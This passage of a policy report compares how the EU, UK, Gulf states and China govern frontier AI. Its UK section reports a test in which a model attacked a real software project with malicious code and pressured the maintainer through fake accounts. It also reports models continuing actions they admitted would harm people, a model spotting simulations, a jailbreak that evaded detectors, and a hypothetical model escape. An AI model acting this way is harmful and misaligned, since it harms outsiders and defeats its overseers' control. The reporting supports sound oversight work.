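Staffing is one reason for doubt. In June the AI Office had more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission is hiring, and members of a panel of 60 independent experts contributed questions to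 the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a few dozen officials have to read and challenge the safety case for every major model sold in Europe, and they face calls to spend more time on other harms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, warned the Commission against devoting its resources solely to cyberattacks and loss of control.

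US opposition may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. The Trump administration has treated European action against American technology companies as an attack on US commerce. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared the administration would see enforcement of the AI Act the same way. The AI Office has not yet tested this, because its questions place little burden on companies.

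### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU also softened the Act through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. According to the text from the Council of the EU, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

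The Omnibus left the duties for models with systemic risk in place. Lawfare found that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and those powers began on August 2 as scheduled. For catastrophic risk, the Omnibus is therefore a better sign than its reputation suggests. European legislators came under heavy pressure to weaken the Act, but they mostly postponed ordinary product regulation. Still, the Omnibus showed that the EU will rewrite deadlines when industry complains and officials fall behind, and it could do the same to the model rules.

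One older delay does apply to frontier models. The rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models but only in 2027 for those on the market before August 2, 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Mistral

Mistral opposed the rules it now has to follow. In late 2023, as the EU institutions negotiated the final text, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, lobbied for a lighter law. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position that November, proposing codes of conduct instead of binding duties on models. The final text did impose binding duties on models, but it confined the strictest ones to the few models above the threshold. In July 2025 Mensch was one of more than 40 European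 executives who asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules for models. Mistral announced that month that it would sign the Code.

Lobbying alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since companies with elaborate safety teams also lobby. Mistral's failure to publish a safety framework by February 2025, as it had promised when it signed the Seoul commitments, is stronger evidence.

How can the jurisdiction with the most demanding law be home to such a company? Part of the answer may be that the demanding part of the law doesn't apply to all of its models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the learned numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. It would reach the threshold at

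10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10¹¹) ≈ 13.6 trillion tokens.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is bigger, with 675 billion parameters, but it uses only about 41 billion of them for any one token. By the same calculation, it would reach the threshold at roughly 41 trillion training tokens. Mistral has not published how many tokens it used to train either model. Developers that do publish this figure reported roughly 15 to 36 trillion for large models in 2024 and 2025. If Mistral used similar amounts, the older model was probably above the threshold, while the newer and better one could be below it. The Commission could still designate Large 3, but it would have to justify the decision.

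If Large 2 is above the threshold, the grace period gives Mistral until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Mistral has to comply now for any model that is both new enough and large enough, but outsiders might still see very little, because the framework and the model report go to the AI Office. They could struggle to tell whether Mistral had been thorough or negligent. The AI Office can tell if it reads the reports and tests the models, but it has had the power to insist on both only since August.

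The AI Office also faces a political difficulty. Since the suspension of Fable 5, European governments have had more reason to want a strong developer of their own, and Mistral is the obvious candidate. But if the AI Office fined OpenAI and excused Mistral, it would confirm the American complaint that the Act is protectionist. Mistral may well have been among the European companies that received questions in August, but the AI Office has paid closest attention to incidents involving American models.

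Mistral's case is limited evidence for either side about European governance. Its models trail the best American and Chinese ones, so lighter scrutiny may be proportionate to the danger, and Europe has never had to restrain a home-grown developer at the frontier. The case does support the argument for supplying allies in one respect. If Mistral received many more chips and trained much larger models, those models would clearly pass the Act's systemic-risk threshold, and the company would be accountable to a regulator for tests and safeguards that it can perhaps avoid now. Its weights would still be a problem, because the Act does not forbid developers from publishing the weights of systemic-risk models.

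### Models trained and used elsewhere

A model comes under the Act when its developer puts it on the European market, wherever it was trained. The Commission's guidelines count posting weights for public download as putting a model on the market. An OpenAI model trained in Texas and a DeepSeek model trained in Hangzhou therefore carry the same duties as a Mistral model trained in France. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

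In principle, Europe's law can make a model safer even when Europe doesn't host the chips. It works best on companies that have European customers to lose. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory that publishes free weights and earns almost nothing in the EU.

A developer can also keep its model out of Europe. EU officials spent months in 2026 asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, which was not on general sale. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman promised the AI Office would get access, if needed, once its powers began. That is plausible for a model sold in the EU, but the legal basis is much less clear if the model never enters the European market. The June suspension also showed that the US government can cut off European access whatever the developer wants.

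The greatest uncertainty is whether the Act covers what a company does before releasing a model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers testing, which is when the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. But Article 55, quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, supports the opposite reading, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. The AI Office's questions about containment suggest that it reads its powers broadly, but no court has decided whether the Act applies before release.

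Suppose a company in California trains a model and uses it only to speed up its own research. The model escapes its test environment and disables a hospital network in Lyon. If the company later sells the model in France, it must account for the escape in its risk assessment. If it never sells the model, the AI Office may have no authority over that model, though the office could still question the company about the other models it sells in Europe.

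The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model its developer uses only internally can be exempt from the rules, unless it is a model with systemic risk. On that reading, the location of the chips matters for internal use, because Mistral would owe the full set of duties for a very large model that only its own staff used in France, while an American company doing the same in the United States would not.

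## The UK AI Security Institute and testing without a statute

Britain relies on the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a team of government scientists who test frontier models with the developers' permission. Britain does not impose legal duties on developers as the EU does, and it lacks the US government's influence over the leading companies.

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had launched that spring with £100 million. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a directorate of the science department. No statute defines its powers, so ministers can expand, redirect or close it without asking Parliament. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (UK government, 2025) calls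 its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. AISI's publication list includes partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under an April 2024 agreement, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, also test models together. That year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

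Developers give AISI more access to their models than they give their customers. AISI can switch off the filters that block help with hacking, and for some studies it reads everything a model writes while reasoning. It can test with the filters on to measure how well the developer has protected its product, and with them off to measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the areas AISI has tested. For cyber security, AISI builds a simulated computer network and has the model work alone, over many steps, towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI has also tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk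 and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed instance of it.

AISI's first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), covered more than 30 models. On average, models completed 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) adds that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. Every model tested, including those from developers with elaborate safety programmes, was still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

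Before then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. AISI had not listed a second edition of the report by late October 2026, but it now publishes much more about individual models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can therefore learn more about American models from the British government than from CAISI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

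### When a model does badly

AISI's findings have changed at least one developer's safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said testers from AISI and CAISI had found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the company's detectors missed them. Anthropic said it then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the one exploit. This is the company's own account of its diligence, but it also amounts to an admission that government testers found a flaw its own staff had missed.

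Anthropic could have ignored the finding. If AISI discovered, a week before a launch, that a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, it could tell the developer, suggest a repair and test it. It could also warn ministers and the American government, and publish what it found. But if the developer decided to launch anyway, neither AISI nor any other British authority would have a specific power to stop it. Britain's best hope might be to persuade the US Commerce Department to intervene, as the department has already forced one model offline.

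Publication can also come too late to affect a launch. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release in early September 2026. On September 28, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked outside software projects without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI built that simulation after one of its own tests went wrong. During a cyber test in late July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

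AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4, a week after its security staff noticed unusual traffic. AISI had run the challenge 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 runs (3%). AISI had switched off the filters used in the customer versions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

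AISI blamed itself for much of what happened:

- It had given the models open internet access, a risk it had accepted with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.
- Nobody was watching the runs with monitoring built for the purpose, so the activity went on from July 25 to July 28.
- Mistakes in the task instructions led the model in some runs to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, though it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.
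- The instructions did not tell the model to leave outsiders alone.

It has since stopped allowing open internet access as standard and promised monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen.

In October AISI published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it acted and added evidence that the maintainer was real. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and separately asked it whether continuing would do harm. They repeated this with other models. Six of the seven often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison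 because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the result.

AISI was unusually candid for a government body. It listed its own errors, shared the transcripts with the evaluation group METR for an independent review, and published findings that embarrassed two companies whose goodwill it depends on. A tester captured by those companies would probably not have done that. But this openness was AISI's choice, and a future director or minister could choose differently. The incident also exposed a weakness in AISI's own safety practice, because it had connected a highly capable model to the open internet with the model's filters off. By AISI's own account, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

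### Access by invitation

A month after the first incident report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 after declining to submit it to AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). According to Jones, it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Later in September, Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

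Anthropic may have been wary of sending its strongest model abroad after the suspension in June, and with good reason. It had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations and said that it was working with the US government to widen access. There is no evidence that it was punishing AISI for bad publicity. If the US government's wishes were behind the decision, AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

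Cooperation continued. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and Järviniemi and colleagues were able to include Mythos 5.1 in their October experiments. AISI also drew on pre-deployment tests for its December warning about monitoring. However, tests done after a model's release come too late to inform the decision to release it.

### The missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, and after a change of prime minister, Britain has no frontier AI law, and there is no sign of a government bill to create one. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

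In the meantime, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of security measures on October 12. According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), the package includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. AISI set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and plans to work out the details with industry. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has separately proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

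*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Officials have no statutory power to obtain a model for testing or to halt its deployment. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the committee judged the safeguards for publishing weights and the protection of whistleblowers insufficient. It makes recommendations on each gap but doubts that any single approach will be enough. It suggests targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

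According to the committee, Britain fails most of the criteria that matter for catastrophic risk. It does well on independent testing, although developers decide whether that testing takes place.

### Trust or compulsion

Defenders of the British approach can point to Mythos. In the spring, AISI evaluated the preview version and published the results while EU officials, who had a far stronger law but could not yet enforce it, were still asking Anthropic for access. Companies are also more candid with a partner than with a regulator. This counts in favour of the American scheme too, but it matters even more here because AISI needs unfiltered models and their private reasoning. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. AISI also recruits people who could work at the laboratories,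 and some of them might not want to become inspectors.

Voluntary testing can make as many models safe as compulsory testing if companies are more candid with AISI when they volunteer. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers build 100 dangerous models and voluntarily submit 90 of them. AISI finds the danger in 70% of those, and the developers fix 80% of the dangers found, which makes about 50 models safe (100 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). Now suppose that a law requires developers to submit all 100 models and fix every danger AISI finds. If companies become so guarded that AISI finds only half of the dangers, the law also makes 50 models safe.

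However, the first calculation assumes that developers are as likely to submit dangerous models as any others. As under the voluntary American scheme, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. If developers submit half of the dangerous models, voluntary testing makes only 28 of them safe. The events of September show that a developer can skip the test when it has a reason to, and that AISI can't find out beforehand what it is missing. They don't prove that companies hold back dangerous models more often than others.

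A law could preserve much of the companies' candour by keeping testing separate from regulation. Developers would have to give AISI access to a model before releasing it in Britain, while ministers or another body would decide how to act on the results. The committee also wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Companies might still become more guarded, but they already face a regulator in Brussels with powers over access, so a similar British duty would be less of a change for them than it would have been in 2023.

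Such a law would have limited reach. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and a British authority's main threat would be to keep a model out of the British market. It could not have used that threat to gain access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. AISI may be able to test models like that one only if the developer invites it to, and companies are willing to do so because of its expertise.

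AISI is therefore a very good testing body within a weak system of governance. It probably makes American models somewhat safer, and it gives the public evidence about them that the US government does not. This is a reason to give AISI access to models wherever they are trained, but only a modest reason to put more chips in Britain, because a company that trained a frontier model in a British data centre would have no legal duty to let AISI test it.

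## Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the newest large buyers among the allied states. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have limited both countries' access to advanced chips. Eighteen months later, the UAE's government and its main AI company could buy them without a licence. Neither country has a frontier developer, so the deals are a good test of whether the US government asks how a partner will govern frontier AI before helping to host it there.

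### Promises, licences and deliveries

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the launch of the largest project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the biggest of its kind outside the United States, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

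The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion venture whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE were discussing exports of 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025). G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

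The licences came more slowly and covered fewer chips than the plan had set out. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the first ones, in the autumn of 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. That November, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of G42's annual share under the plan. Humain had announced the same day that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to KFGO, so its licence covered about 6% of them.

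According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. The official announcements don't give a total for deliveries to either country.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may receive advanced chips there without a licence:

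- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in response to press reports that the rule had freed the country from licensing. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again.

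G42 executives have therefore held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report described by TNW. American ownership would give Washington more oversight of G42, but the company would still have no federal duty to test its models, because American developers have none.

The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its latest expansion, announced with Nvidia in October, is only 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports.

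### The conditions

American and Emirati officials often describe the security conditions on these chips as strict. Outsiders can read very few of them.

| Condition | What is known | Can outsiders read the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients | The July rule names them and keeps the general bans on certain uses and users | Yes |
| Access control | G42 runs a "Regulated Technology Environment" with physical and cybersecurity protocols | No |
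| Customer screening | The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts service to Chinese companies | Yes, but not G42's own screening rules |
| Chinese equipment | G42 removed its Huawei hardware, and the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China | No |
| Reporting | The November 2025 licences carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | No |
| Inspection | Officials describe regular audits, outside checks and a monitoring system open to the US government | No |

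The claims about audits and outside checks come from the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. G42 says its compliance framework is approved under Commerce Department guidelines, in a statement reproduced by AI Spectrum India. These claims may be true, but they come from the parties that wanted the chips. Even though it favours the exports, the Middle East Institute (2026) wants Washington to publish the requirements.

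Public accounts of the monitoring system seem to differ on whether it has been built, which shows why publication would help. The system, which officials call a "common operating picture", is meant to let the US government confirm that nobody is using G42's chips in breach of American export rules. G42 said in a statement on its November 2025 licence that the approval built on a common operating picture the two countries had developed. In February 2026 a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build one. In April the State Department said G42 and its partners were "exploring" one, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 may have used the phrase more loosely than the officials did, but the public can't tell whether the system was running when the first chips arrived.

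The July rule may also have removed some existing conditions. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, point out that Commerce had attached its security terms to export licences, which G42 no longer needs. They add that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. They also identified Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres as a gap. The worldwide rule on remote access, which took effect in November, has since closed much of it.

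A published rule requires exporters to show that a Chinese company screens its remote users before they can sell it H200 chips. But the July rule allows G42 to receive much better chips without such proof. Washington presumably trusts G42 because of what the company has agreed to in private.

Huawei used to supply G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment, which G42 promised in late 2023 to phase out, according to Fortune (2023). G42 had removed the equipment by April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a board seat. The change was expensive, which is good evidence that G42 will do a lot to keep its access to American technology. But Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had a presence elsewhere in the UAE in 2025, and a source had told Reuters of organised chip smuggling to China from countries including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with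 US after past curbs over China*.

The known export conditions cover only who gets the chips and who can use them. They could keep a Chinese laboratory off G42's servers, but they would not require G42 or Humain to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They also give nobody the power to stop the model's release.

### Governing AI in the Gulf

Belfield wrote in 2024 that neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had an effective regime for frontier AI, and neither appears to have passed a binding law on frontier models since. A Saudi draft law published in 2025 deals with whose rules apply to data centres that serve foreign governments and companies, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Neither state has a testing body comparable to the UK AISI, and neither was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024.

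G42 did more than the law requires by publishing a safety framework in February 2025, as it had pledged under the Seoul commitments. The framework covers biological threats and cyberattacks. On this measure it did better than Mistral, which works under a much stronger legal system. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre that develops the Falcon models, made the same pledge and missed the deadline.

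A voluntary framework needs someone outside the company who can check whether the company follows it. Suppose an engineer at G42 learns that managers have skipped tests the company promised to run. In California, a safety engineer could report this to the attorney general, and the law would protect them from being fired. In Abu Dhabi, the engineer would be accusing a company controlled by the national security adviser, in a country without a free press or courts independent of its rulers. Many engineers there are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on their job. Saudi Arabia has the same problem because the state owns Humain, the company it would have to police.

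Close state control could help in an emergency. A ruler who believed a model was dangerous could have it switched off within the hour, without a statute or a lawsuit. But this would prevent a catastrophe only if someone told the ruler about the danger and he cared more about it than about the national project and its reputation.

Surveillance is a separate concern. The New York Times reported in 2019 that ToTok, a messaging app with corporate links to G42, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. A government that monitors its critics closely may misuse large amounts of computing power, and CEPA reports that opponents of the chip sales object to strengthening undemocratic states for similar reasons. This is a serious argument against the sales, but it is less relevant to whether a Gulf laboratory would lose control of a model or let a terrorist use one.

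### Data centres in a war zone

Missiles turned out to be a more immediate threat than chips leaking to China, which had been the focus of most debate about the Gulf deals. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

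In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times confirmed through two sources that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack.

The UAE is now revising its plans. Officials expect to finish the first phase with extra protection and to spread the rest of the project over several sites. They are considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned, and the first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026.

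The risk of attack on a data centre matters for AI governance because it could make model weights easier to steal. Destroying the data centre would not itself release a pathogen or cause a loss of control. Each data centre that runs a frontier model holds a copy of its weights, and every extra site needs its own guards, vetted staff and inspections. Dispersing the campus therefore makes it harder to bomb but gives thieves more places to try. A developer might also have to move its weights in a hurry during an attack, when people are most likely to skip security procedures. Leber and colleagues worry about theft for another reason, which is that the July rule left the US government with less visibility into Gulf data centres and less legal authority over them.

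### K2-Think and the Chinese model underneath

The UAE's K2-Think shows that a state can receive American chips and still depend on Chinese models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the reasoning model with G42 in September 2025. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that it builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

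The base model has about 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba reported training it on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training compute was

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Abu Dhabi team then trained the model further to reason through problems, which normally takes far less computation. Most of the compute behind an Emirati model was therefore Alibaba's, even though export controls exist partly to limit what Alibaba can train.

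K2-Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba's choices about training data and safety also affected it. Its developers could test Qwen and adjust its behaviour, but they could not inspect everything that had gone into it. If Alibaba had left dangerous knowledge of biology in the base model, the Emirati version would probably have contained it too. Governance in Abu Dhabi could reduce that risk only by catching the problem after Alibaba had trained the model.

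Graylin and Rosenwasser cite K2-Think, along with Singapore's national model, to argue that American restrictions push other countries towards Chinese models. K2-Think is weak evidence for this, because its developers released it four months after Washington had promised the UAE an enormous supply of chips and nine months before the suspension of Fable 5. The simpler explanation is that they built it on Qwen because Qwen was good and free, and saved them the cost of training a base model. In January 2026 the university released a second version, built on its own base model. This suggests a developer with enough computing power can stop depending on a Chinese model, which is an argument for supplying the chips.

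### Alliance, money and the alternatives

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the UAE's upgrade by citing its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support during the war with Iran. The July rule adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. The closest the rule comes to governance is its praise for Emirati export controls, but Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only country in its new group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

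Some critics suspect private motives as well. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee report that Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, later used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion deal, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The July rule promises favourable review of licences involving MGX. Helberg denies that the money bought access, saying Washington wants to export AI chips anyway, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. The official reasons alone show that the UAE did not earn its status by governing frontier AI well.

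A state admitted for the wrong reasons could still be a safe host. The best defence of the deals is that American companies would run most of the chips. An OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi has been through the same tests as the same model in Texas, and OpenAI still has its duties under California law. To show how much this helps, the table reuses the earlier calculation, in which denial moves 0.2 of capability to the allies and the failure rates are 0.1 for established allies and 0.3 for a careless new host. The total without denial was 0.17.

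| Who controls the extra 0.2 | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| American companies only | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13 |
| American companies four fifths, a careless local company one fifth | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.138 |
| Half each | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| The local company only | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.17 |

The figures are illustrative, and G42 may be more careful than assumed in the table. Under the split discussed in 2025, most of the benefit of moving compute to allies remains. But the July rule doesn't set a split. G42 and the Emirati armed forces may buy as many chips as they can get, and the more chips they control, the more the outcome depends on local governance. The table also leaves out theft, which would be a danger even at a site that an American company ran well.

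Defenders of the deals also argue that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf would drive it towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration made this argument when it scrapped the Diffusion Framework. The argument is weaker for chips than for models. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* observes that Chinese firms could not match American chips in quantity or quality, because export controls deny them the tools to make better ones. A Gulf state that loses American chips therefore can't easily replace them with Chinese ones, though it can quickly download Chinese models such as Qwen.

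That weakness gave Washington a strong bargaining position. Short of refusing the chips, it could have supplied them in return for safety frameworks, outside tests before release and inspection of how each site protects model weights, much as Belfield proposed. G42 gave up Huawei and let Microsoft audit its use of American technology, so it might well have agreed. Commerce will have another chance to set such conditions before G42's approval expires in April 2027. The July rule's criteria for companies that apply are US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but the rule does not mention how the applicant tests its models.

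## China's rules for AI and how far they reach catastrophic risk

China, the main state that US export controls exclude, has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. American companies need no such approval at home. Whether the Chinese rules lower catastrophic risk depends on what officials check before approving a service.

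Officials describe their aim as *anquan*, a word that covers both "safety" and "security". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) note that the word has more often meant public safety and social stability than protection against weapons or loss of control.

### What binds a company

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
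|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | Binding | Security assessment and registration of services for the Chinese public | Officials can refuse or suspend a service, mainly over its content |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content (September 2025) | Binding | Visible labels and hidden markers on synthetic text, images, sound and video | Very little |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Statute, addressed to the state | Support for AI research and infrastructure, better ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision | A basis for later rules, but no new duty on developers |
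| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents | Direct, for loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Precautions against a long list of risks | Direct, for cyberattacks and loss of control |

China's binding rules for AI companies have little to do with catastrophic risk, which is addressed in documents that companies don't have to follow. A new clause in the Cybersecurity Law could eventually lead to binding rules on catastrophic risk. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, describes the clause as a sign of continued policy attention. A statute is also harder to drop than a ministry's measures. But the clause directs the government to strengthen supervision without specifying what developers must test.

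### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model near the frontier and wants to offer it as a chatbot in China.

1. The company tests the model and its training data against a national standard, or hires an assessor to do so.
2. It files a security assessment with the CAC's provincial office, together with its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
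3. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model, then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing. Either office can ask for changes or refuse.
4. If the CAC accepts the application, it adds the service to a public register and the company can launch.
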